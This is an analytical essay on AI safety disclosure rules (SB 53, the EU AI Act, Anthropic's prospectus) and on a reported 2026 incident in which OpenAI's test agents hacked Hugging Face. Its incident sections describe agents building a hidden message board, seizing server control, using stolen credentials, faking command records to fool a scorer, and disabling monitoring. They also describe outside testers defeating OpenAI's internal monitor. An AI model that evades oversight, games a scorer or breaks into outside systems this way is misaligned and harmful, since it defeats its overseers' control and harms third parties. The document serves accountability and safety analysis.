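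OpenAI replied that the safeguards were not required, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It argued that they apply only when a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods, and it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. OpenAI had already given this interpretation in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning in future versions.

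Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside summary of the framework's 2025 revision, gives OpenAI a little support. It lists the internal safeguards among the consequences of a High rating but adds "probably". However, it doesn't mention autonomy as a condition, and OpenAI conceded that its own text could give the impression that the safeguards were always required. If a company can interpret an unclear rule on the day it releases a model, it can choose the interpretation that permits the release.

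Even if OpenAI's interpretation is right, its evidence about the model was thin. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, and it relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of computer tasks. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI said that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed its conclusion.

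The most damaging passage in the system card is about monitoring. OpenAI had been using software to review its staff's sessions with the model afterwards. It wrote that this "does not protect against harm" in a way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which it would argue that its internal safeguards were good enough. So if the clause applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's own account suggests that the company did not meet it. The same passage contains the line about "accelerating work" that OpenAI later repeated to the Future of Life Institute.

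The ambiguity might help OpenAI less in court than it did in the press. SB 53 excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A judge would have to decide what the clause meant and might well accept OpenAI's interpretation, but sincerely misreading its own rule would not automatically protect the company.

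The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no penalty or ruling on the complaint appears to have followed. The argument about autonomy resumed in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) writes in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that the models had reportedly operated independently for days. "So where are the safeguards now," asked Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder. The break-in involved newer models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, but it makes the same defence harder for OpenAI to use again.

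### A second complaint, about missing ratings

In September the Midas Project made an accusation that is easier to check. According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian report on the dispute, the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May calls for rating each new model from one to three in four areas: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings in the system cards for the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

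OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said it had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it described as the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the newer document explains how those practices align with regulations. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment they carry out under their framework. If OpenAI rated its models for loss of control, those results would seem to belong in the system cards. If it did not, it needs to explain why its framework didn't require ratings. OpenAI's best answer is that only the Preparedness Framework counts under the law, but then the purpose of the ratings in the other document is unclear. A company with two frameworks should state which one it accepts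 as legally binding.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models that could pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission, test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

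According to the European Commission, most developers of such models have signed a voluntary code of practice to meet these duties. Under the code's safety and security chapter, they write a framework and a report on each model and send both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. They have to publish only summaries, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. California is stricter because large developers must always publish their frameworks. The AI Act itself requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but they provide the technical documentation to the AI Office on request.

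Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Meta refused, complaining that the code went well beyond the AI Act. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to show its compliance another way.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can now request documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The procedural rules took effect on August 10. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), they cover how companies must give access to a model and how the Commission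 appoints independent experts. SB 53 gives California no comparable right to test a model.

The Commission used the new powers within the month to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). It asked what they had done about safety and security and how they trained their models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the questions also covered copyright.

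The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said it had not written to every developer because it was already in close dialogue with some of them. Whether a company received a request is therefore poor evidence of the Commission's suspicion or approval. No company appears to have published its reply or been fined yet.

The requests are still a big improvement on a senator's letter, because the AI Act allows fines for failing to answer and for giving "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. Kwon's reply to the senators about OpenAI's computing pledge left out both the amount and the steps taken. If the Commission had asked the same question under these powers, it could have fined OpenAI for that omission.

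### Audits and the next laws

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors and disclose how far they were involved with each model. It doesn't require an independent audit, so a developer could truthfully report that its assessors did very little. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, and California passed two laws concerning AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

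Congress could override some of this, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In September, senators were debating a proposal to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof of reasonable safety measures, but the public would learn little more from it unless the answers were published.

### What companies may redact

Under SB 53, a company may redact a published document where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it redacted and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

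The case for redaction is strongest for security, since details of a company's defences would help an attacker. Trade secrets are more contentious, and in December 2025 xAI went to court over them to block a different California law, which makes developers disclose what data they trained their models on. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's argument that such details are "valuable precisely because they are not public". California answered that the law does not force companies to reveal trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026).

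The objection to redaction is that the company decides what is necessary. SB 53 partly addresses this, because the original should still exist if an investigator doubts a redaction, and the company can get into trouble for falsifying its published explanation of the redaction. How much a reader learns depends on how specific the explanation is. An outside reviewer could confirm "We removed two paragraphs on how our monitor detects sabotage" in minutes, while "we removed confidential information" could cover anything.

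Omission is probably a bigger problem than redaction. SB 53 mostly requires summaries, and a company can leave an awkward fact out of a summary. Readers can see a redaction and ask about it, but they may never notice an omission. A rule that listed the minimum contents of each summary, such as the tests run, the scores and the dates, would help more than tighter limits on redaction.

### What Anthropic told investors

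Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and 93 of its 335 pages cover risks. The prospectus's statements about ordinary safety work are more useful for judging the company's other answers than its warnings about human extinction, which got much of the attention.

Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company said it could not guarantee that its safeguards would be adequate or that it would correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. It also admitted that its filters and monitoring might be out of date or disabled by accident. According to the filing, as quoted by CBS News, if Anthropic's models help to build their successors, they could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

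*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes a draft of the filing that Reuters saw in September. In the draft, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. The company also wrote that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models is "inherent to remaining at the frontier". This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise to pace the training and release of AI for as long as safety requires. Anthropic can reply that it would still delay a particular model it considered unsafe, but investors who read the filing would expect delays to be rare.

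Anthropic's safety framework gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust a role in overseeing some risk decisions. According to thezvi, who read the filing closely, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This matters to anyone relying on the trust as an independent check.

Securities law makes these statements more credible than a blog post, because investors who sue over a false prospectus generally don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. But the law protects people who lose money on shares, so a false statement about safety that made no difference to investors would not give them a case, even if it mattered a great deal to everyone else.

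Risk warnings also tend to use the word "could", which is misleading if the event has already happened, and US courts have allowed investors to sue over this. Anthropic avoided the problem for at least one risk by following its warning that hackers could misuse its models with a description of a 2025 incident, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to attack about 30 targets. Anthropic also warns that models might gain access to other companies' systems. Borak lists its models among those involved in recent hacking incidents, so readers can check whether Anthropic describes any actual incidents alongside that warning too.

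### When a false answer is unlawful

The three sets of rules treat mistakes very differently.

| Type of answer | What the company can get into trouble for | Is an honest mistake an excuse? | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any statement covered by SB 53 | A materially false or misleading claim about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, or whether it follows its framework | Yes, if the statement was reasonable | California's Attorney General |
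| Reply to an EU information request | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | Not if the company was negligent | The European Commission |
| US prospectus | A materially false or misleading statement or omission | Generally not, for the company itself | Investors and the US securities regulator |

SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk is the broadest in one respect, because it isn't limited to official filings. A company could also break it in a reply to a journalist, a senator or the Future of Life Institute. The ban therefore gives some legal force to the answers researchers get to voluntary questionnaires, although the researchers can't enforce it themselves. Older laws may also apply. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in.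 The suit, brought under the state's general unfair competition law, is partly about allegedly misleading statements on safety.

Companies can respond to this by telling the truth or by saying less. Neither SB 53 nor securities law requires a company to answer a voluntary survey, and a lawyer worried about penalties may advise leaving difficult questions unanswered. Vague answers also carry less legal risk, because US courts often dismiss general optimism as something no reasonable investor would rely on. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI took a greater legal risk by describing how much its monitoring covers than by writing of "accelerating work", because an investigator could demand the monitoring logs.

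## The Hugging Face break-in: what OpenAI disclosed and what investigators asked

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit security holes. It ran many copies of them as agents in a closed environment, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Hundreds of agents joined an attack on Hugging Face over the internet, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into its systems, collected login credentials and downloaded private code. The public broadcaster KQED notes that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

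### When OpenAI knew and when it told the public

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) provides most of what the public knows about the warning signs. The internal server in the table supplied the agents with software packages.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | Agents in training leave each other messages on the server and use it to reach the internet | An internal team notices an agent doing both |
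| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about agents in a hacking test | Responders find that the agents are using the server as a message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | A second alert follows an outage of the server | Responders discover that agents have administrator control of it; OpenAI takes it offline, fixes weaknesses and resumes testing on July 7 |
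| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then cuts them off | OpenAI does not notice |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the attack | It tells Hugging Face and stops the tests |
| July 21 | | OpenAI tells the public |
| August 5 | | OpenAI describes the message board and its history since May at Black Hat, a security conference |
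| August 26 | | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside reviewers publish theirs |

OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents were responsible, then told the public within a day. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating, so it might soon have traced the attack to OpenAI anyway.

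The alert on June 27 is the most damaging part of the timeline. OpenAI's monitoring worked that day, and the responders correctly identified what the agents were doing. The agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before and kept using that control until July 4. The responders do not seem to have discovered that the agents had it until July 5.

OpenAI writes that in early July the message board's existence and the importance of the agents' messages "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". If so, either what the responders learned on June 27 did not reach those leaders, or the leaders did not recognize its importance. Better monitoring software would not fix either problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on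 others. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Another early sign was that OpenAI's agents began using strangers' Hugging Face credentials almost two months before they broke into the company. On May 13 an agent used a credential exposed online to look for a file. On May 26 agents found six more credentials and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the May 26 activity was connected to the July attack.

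OpenAI's account developed over several weeks. OpenAI (2026) published its first notice under the mild title *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* and later added dated updates. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that the company later disclosed limited use of four accounts on outside services. He argues that a company can revise its account as long as it does so openly, which seems right because early reports about a break-in are often wrong.

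OpenAI also said that Astra, its next major model, was not involved. That may be true of the attack on Hugging Face, but the statement does not cover a later break-in at OpenAI itself. According to the technical report, on July 19, six days after the Hugging Face attack ended, an unreleased model from the same family as Astra used material left over from the earlier attack to regain administrator control of the server.

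### What the outside reviewers could confirm

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risks, to investigate how the models had behaved. The two nonprofits published a joint report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

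The reviewers' report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But the reviewers' covers a much shorter period. OpenAI set the review period as June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts were from July 7 or later. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

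| Subject | OpenAI's account | METR and Redwood's account |
|---|---|---|
| Models involved | Mainly an unreleased research model; GPT-5.6 Sol also took part | The same two models made up about 95% and 5% of the agents; a small amount of activity by others is possible |
| Why the agents attacked Hugging Face | They were looking for material that would help them with their test tasks | They mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it |
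| Whether the safeguards on OpenAI's products would have helped | They would have detected the activity as unsafe | Not investigated, but filters against hacking would probably have blocked many of the actions |
| Warning signs in May | Described with dates | Not investigated |
| Attacks on OpenAI's own systems after July 13 | Described | Not investigated |
| OpenAI's response and planned fixes | Described | Not investigated |

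The outsiders therefore checked the models' actions much more thoroughly than the company's. The evidence that OpenAI's staff saw warnings and let the tests continue comes almost entirely from OpenAI. That evidence is credible because it embarrasses the company, but no independent party has confirmed that the list of warnings is complete.

The reviewers estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of the agents took part in the attack. They found that the agents wanted a way to make it look as if they had obtained the answers legitimately. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board. This corrects a popular explanation, which State attorneys general (2026) gave in an August 4 letter to OpenAI, that the intrusion was meant "to steal an answer key".

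This is more worrying than copying answers, because the agents were trying to deceive whoever checked their work. At least 96 transcripts contained faked records of commands, though all the fakes the reviewers found were small experiments. The agents thought the scorer would check how they had reached each answer, but OpenAI had never set up such a check.

The reviewers answered seven questions. They added one at OpenAI's request, about whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour, and found that it had. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to hack in the intended way, and agents given those targets looked for ways to cheat. This finding is useful, but also convenient for OpenAI. The review left out other questions that METR considers important, including how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

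That last omission matters because OpenAI concluded, according to CyberScoop, that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security. A more secure test environment would not stop a model from pursuing goals that its makers did not intend.

The reviewers also could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation would require being able to run every model involved and search the training data. OpenAI first gave the reviewers only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, it invited them back and supplied many more. They then traced a random sample of 100 messages and estimated that the agents in their final set accounted for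 well over 95% of the message board's activity.

Another weakness is that the reviewers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, because they could not read millions of words by hand in six days. Some copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The model also made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The reviewers saw no specific case of it lying, but they say they cannot rule it out.

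### What OpenAI redacted

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the joint report, apart from a general description of the reviewers' scope and terms. It let the reviewers quote 30 extracts of the agents' reasoning word for word. Their private version had more than 100, and they had to paraphrase some of the others. OpenAI also removed some numbers and details of how it had trained and used the main model. It said it made these cuts to protect its intellectual property.

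The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the reviewers' conclusions, except where noted. This is good practice because a reader who trusts METR doesn't have to take OpenAI's word for what is missing. The statement covers only the reviewers' report, not the warning signs in May or OpenAI's handling of them, so it does not refute Senator Hawley's complaint about redactions in OpenAI's own account.

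The documents use different names for the main model. METR calls it HPIM, short for "highly-persistent internal model", OpenAI's summary of August 26 calls it IM1, and the technical report mostly calls it "the internal-only research model".

### What the states and Senator Hawley asked for

The state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter on August 4, three weeks before the technical report came out. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists the letter's main demands. The attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve all relevant records, protect employees who reported unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the kind of testing that had led to the break-in until it could show that the testing was safe.

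Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* reports that the attorneys general also wanted records of cases before July in which models might have used exposed credentials or left notes for future versions of themselves. These requests were well chosen, since OpenAI's report described agents using exposed credentials and leaving notes for one another in May. OpenAI may already have planned to disclose this when it received the letter.

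On August 24 Alabama went further and announced a subpoena. The subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) defined the events it covered partly by reference to OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI had to produce records about anything described there. In the accompanying press release, the Attorney General accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight". OpenAI's report, published two days later, does not support wording that strong, because the company's monitoring produced alerts on June 27 and July 5. The stronger criticism is that people investigated the first alert and did too little about it.

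Along with his 16 questions in September, Hawley asked for records of OpenAI's policies and of how it had handled rogue AI activity, according to *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hawley called it reckless that OpenAI kept testing after it noticed the problem. OpenAI had already published a lot on these subjects, but internal records could add to it.

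| Subject | What OpenAI had already published | What internal records could add |
|---|---|---|
| The decision to continue testing | The dates of the alerts, the advice on June 27 and the restart on July 7 | Who made each decision, what they knew and whether anyone objected |
| Handling of rogue AI activity | A detailed account of the response from July 19 onwards | When senior managers first heard about each earlier warning |
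| Policies | Plans for stronger containment, monitoring and incident response | The rules that staff were supposed to follow in May and June |

Whether "reckless" is fair depends on which decision Hawley means. By the time OpenAI restarted the test on July 7, it had stopped giving new research runs the password that its agents shared, and had blocked the weaknesses it knew about. The agents found another the next day, which OpenAI might not have expected. The advice on June 27 is much harder to defend, because the test continued even though the responders had just found agents using the server to get around its limits.

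Hawley's deadline was October 1. A company can answer a senator privately, so the public learns only what the company or the senator decides to release. This limits how well letters inform people outside Congress, even when the questions are good.

California served its own subpoena around the end of September. Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced a formal investigation of the break-in in September, and said he now had additional questions about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models. When he sued OpenAI in November, his office said the company had not answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. OpenAI said it had engaged constructively with the office to share information. Both statements could be true, because a company can share a lot of material without answering the hardest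 questions.

### What California alleges

Bonta filed the lawsuit in San Francisco on November 16. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) summarizes the accusation that the company misled and endangered the public by "knowingly developing and testing" advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. No court has ruled on these allegations.

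Bonta relies on two legal theories, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The first is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community, such as polluting a river or blocking a road. The second is California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. CBS News, the Los Angeles Times and the Associated Press do not mention SB 53 in their reports on the suit, possibly because the law's duty to report incidents is narrow and might not cover this break-in.

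One difficulty with the nuisance claim is that the known victims of the break-in were companies and some of their users, not the general public. According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, the state argues that rogue agents could interfere with power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. The state will probably have to persuade a judge that the risk of such interference is serious enough, even though it hasn't happened yet. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the world, which may help the state's case.

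The claim about misleading the public depends on what OpenAI said before the attack. According to CBS News, Bonta says OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and with constant oversight. He alleges that it meanwhile ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping from the test environment.

Such an assurance is specific enough to check, and OpenAI's own timeline casts doubt on it. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, and OpenAI did not connect it to its agents until a week after it ended. OpenAI could reply that oversight doesn't require catching everything, and that its monitoring did produce alerts. It still maintains, in a section heading of its technical report, that such tests "were conducted in a secure environment", but a few pages later it describes how agents had got past that environment's controls in May and June.

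Bonta also makes a broader claim, quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive because it has developed models that cheat, conceal their misbehaviour, try to deceive monitors and attack third parties. This claim seems weaker, because OpenAI had published warnings about the dangers of its models for years, and a company can honestly promise to work on safety while building models that misbehave. But according to CBS News, Bonta also notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen one.

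Barmann reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". Neither figure shows how serious the other incidents were, since opening a forbidden web page and breaking into a company could each count as one. To judge the number, readers would need to know when each incident happened, what the agent did, whether it affected anyone outside OpenAI, and how long OpenAI took to notice.

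News reports differ slightly on what the state wants. The Associated Press says Bonta is asking a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, while Barmann says Bonta is seeking monetary damages. An order to change its practices could matter more to OpenAI than the money, because it might affect how the company tests every future model.

### OpenAI's reply that the state has singled it out

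OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the state seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. He said that since the break-in the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals.

He is right that other companies have this problem too. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had accessed the systems of three real organisations during tests, and METR notes that other companies' agents have also set up unauthorised message boards. Bonta's office says it is monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law, but this suit names only OpenAI.

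The reply answers only part of the accusation. The whole industry may struggle to make agents follow instructions, but that doesn't explain why OpenAI let a test continue on June 27. If every major developer knew about the problem, OpenAI would also find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. Its defence would be stronger if it could show that other careful developers had also carried on after similar warnings. That would suggest its decisions were normal at the time, though a court could still find the normal practice too careless.

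### Whether liability discourages candour

The state built part of its case on OpenAI's own publications. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cited an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited research, published about a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Hawley's accusation of recklessness also relies on dates that OpenAI published. A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude that OpenAI should have disclosed less.

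METR provides evidence that this worry already affects what the public reads. In a footnote, the reviewers say they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this influenced some of their judgements while they were drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and they deserve credit for the admission. But the report's tone is probably somewhat gentler than it would have been if OpenAI had been obliged to let them in.

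There are good arguments on the other side. OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the break-in, because Hugging Face had already announced it and had evidence that pointed to OpenAI. If a frank report protected a company from lawsuits over the events it described, any company could escape responsibility by confessing in time. Liability can also encourage honesty. Once several states had told OpenAI to preserve its records, a misleading report would have been very risky, since investigators might later check it against them.

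So far, OpenAI's behaviour fits the second view better. It published the technical report after the states wrote to it, and the report on disabled monitoring after Hawley opened his inquiry. But the suit is too recent to show how companies will react to it. The information most at risk of being withheld is the kind that only the company has, such as the alert on June 27. If OpenAI had left that out, the public might never have heard of it, because Hugging Face could not have revealed it and the outside reviewers barely looked at the period before July 7.

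The kind of publication the state uses also matters. The dates in an incident report describe the company's conduct, and it is hard to see why a court should ignore them. Research on supervising AI models in general describes a problem that every developer needs to understand, and the state can reasonably use it to show that the danger is real. But treating it as evidence of wrongdoing would penalise the company that did the research, while a competitor that never studied the question would have nothing to explain.

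One possible compromise comes from aviation. A reader commenting on the copy of the joint report on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk, criticised OpenAI's restrictive terms and asked for investigators to have "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", referring to the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Failing that, the reader wrote, the law should perhaps require investigations after sufficiently severe incidents. People suing for damages after a crash cannot use the NTSB's final report as evidence, but they can generally use the underlying facts. Under a similar rule for AI, people harmed by a break-in could use an ignored alert as evidence against the company, but not the investigators' opinion about what caused the break-in.

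## Outside reviewers and employees with access to internal evidence

METR spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. It spent longer at Anthropic, where the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and reviewed the part of the company's August risk report on that subject. Readers can therefore compare what Anthropic told the public with what outsiders concluded after seeing its private data.

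Employees see more than outside reviewers do, but they can lose their jobs for describing it. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around October 1, one of whom had been its main technical contact with METR.

### What Anthropic claimed and what METR concluded

Anthropic's risk reports include a section on whether its models could automate research and development. In February 2026 the company argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe this way. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence was an internal survey about how staff used the model, which METR thought showed little because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that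 emerged after the model's release, including its own tests, and wrote that it would probably have disagreed without that evidence.

METR published two versions of this review. One assessed the report as METR first received it, and the other allowed for the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR did the same in March with a report on the risk that a model might sabotage Anthropic's work (METR, 2026). This is good practice because readers can see which mistakes Anthropic would have left in without a reviewer.

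METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking a middle case, in which AI greatly speeds up AI research before it can do all of that research. By August this had become the main question. In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

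The difference matters because a doubling in the pace of AI progress is a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence matched the company's best guess but left out the doubt readers would most want to know about.

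### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

METR got most of the data it asked for, though Anthropic refused to provide information in a few cases. Extracts quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* list benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, staff surveys, internal analyses and about 15 interviews. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models.

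METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, that index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. These estimates are too uncertain to establish that Anthropic's pace has doubled, but they are close enough to two that Anthropic can't dismiss the possibility.

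According to thezvi, a system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models had put the acceleration at about 1.7, and including the company's recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. An outsider who could test only released models could not have made that correction.

Staff opinions were less useful. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR found such answers hard to interpret. People may overestimate their own speed, and someone who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish.

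METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact anything in it that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a warning that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended on that material. The public therefore knows that most of the strongest evidence is missing but can't judge whether it supports the conclusions.

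Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would increase the danger by giving competitors "a roadmap" for going faster. He also cited ordinary commercial secrecy, which is a weaker reason. But his argument about danger implies that a company has the strongest case for hiding its most important discoveries.

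McCandlish announced no correction to the August report. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stood against its safety framework, and describe new safety and security measures.

### Testing before release

Outside testers also examine some models shortly before release, and the system card usually contains the company's account of what they found. METR also publishes its own summaries, and its *Updates* lists one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. A tester's own summary is worth reading alongside the system card because the tester decides what to emphasise. It is weaker confirmation if the company had to approve it, as OpenAI requires for pre-release results.

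Government institutes have less reason to please the companies, but readers still need enough detail to compare the institutes' results with a company's claims. For example, a reader checking a system card against the UK AI Security Institute's findings on cheating would need to know which version of the model the institute tested, for how long, and with which safeguards on. A company may give testers a version without its usual filters, so a bad result might not apply to the product on sale.

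Some outsiders have tested the companies' internal safeguards too. In October METR described how one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that its monitoring covered all standard internal coding agents. Even if so, an agent that exploits one of these vulnerabilities could misbehave without setting off an alarm.

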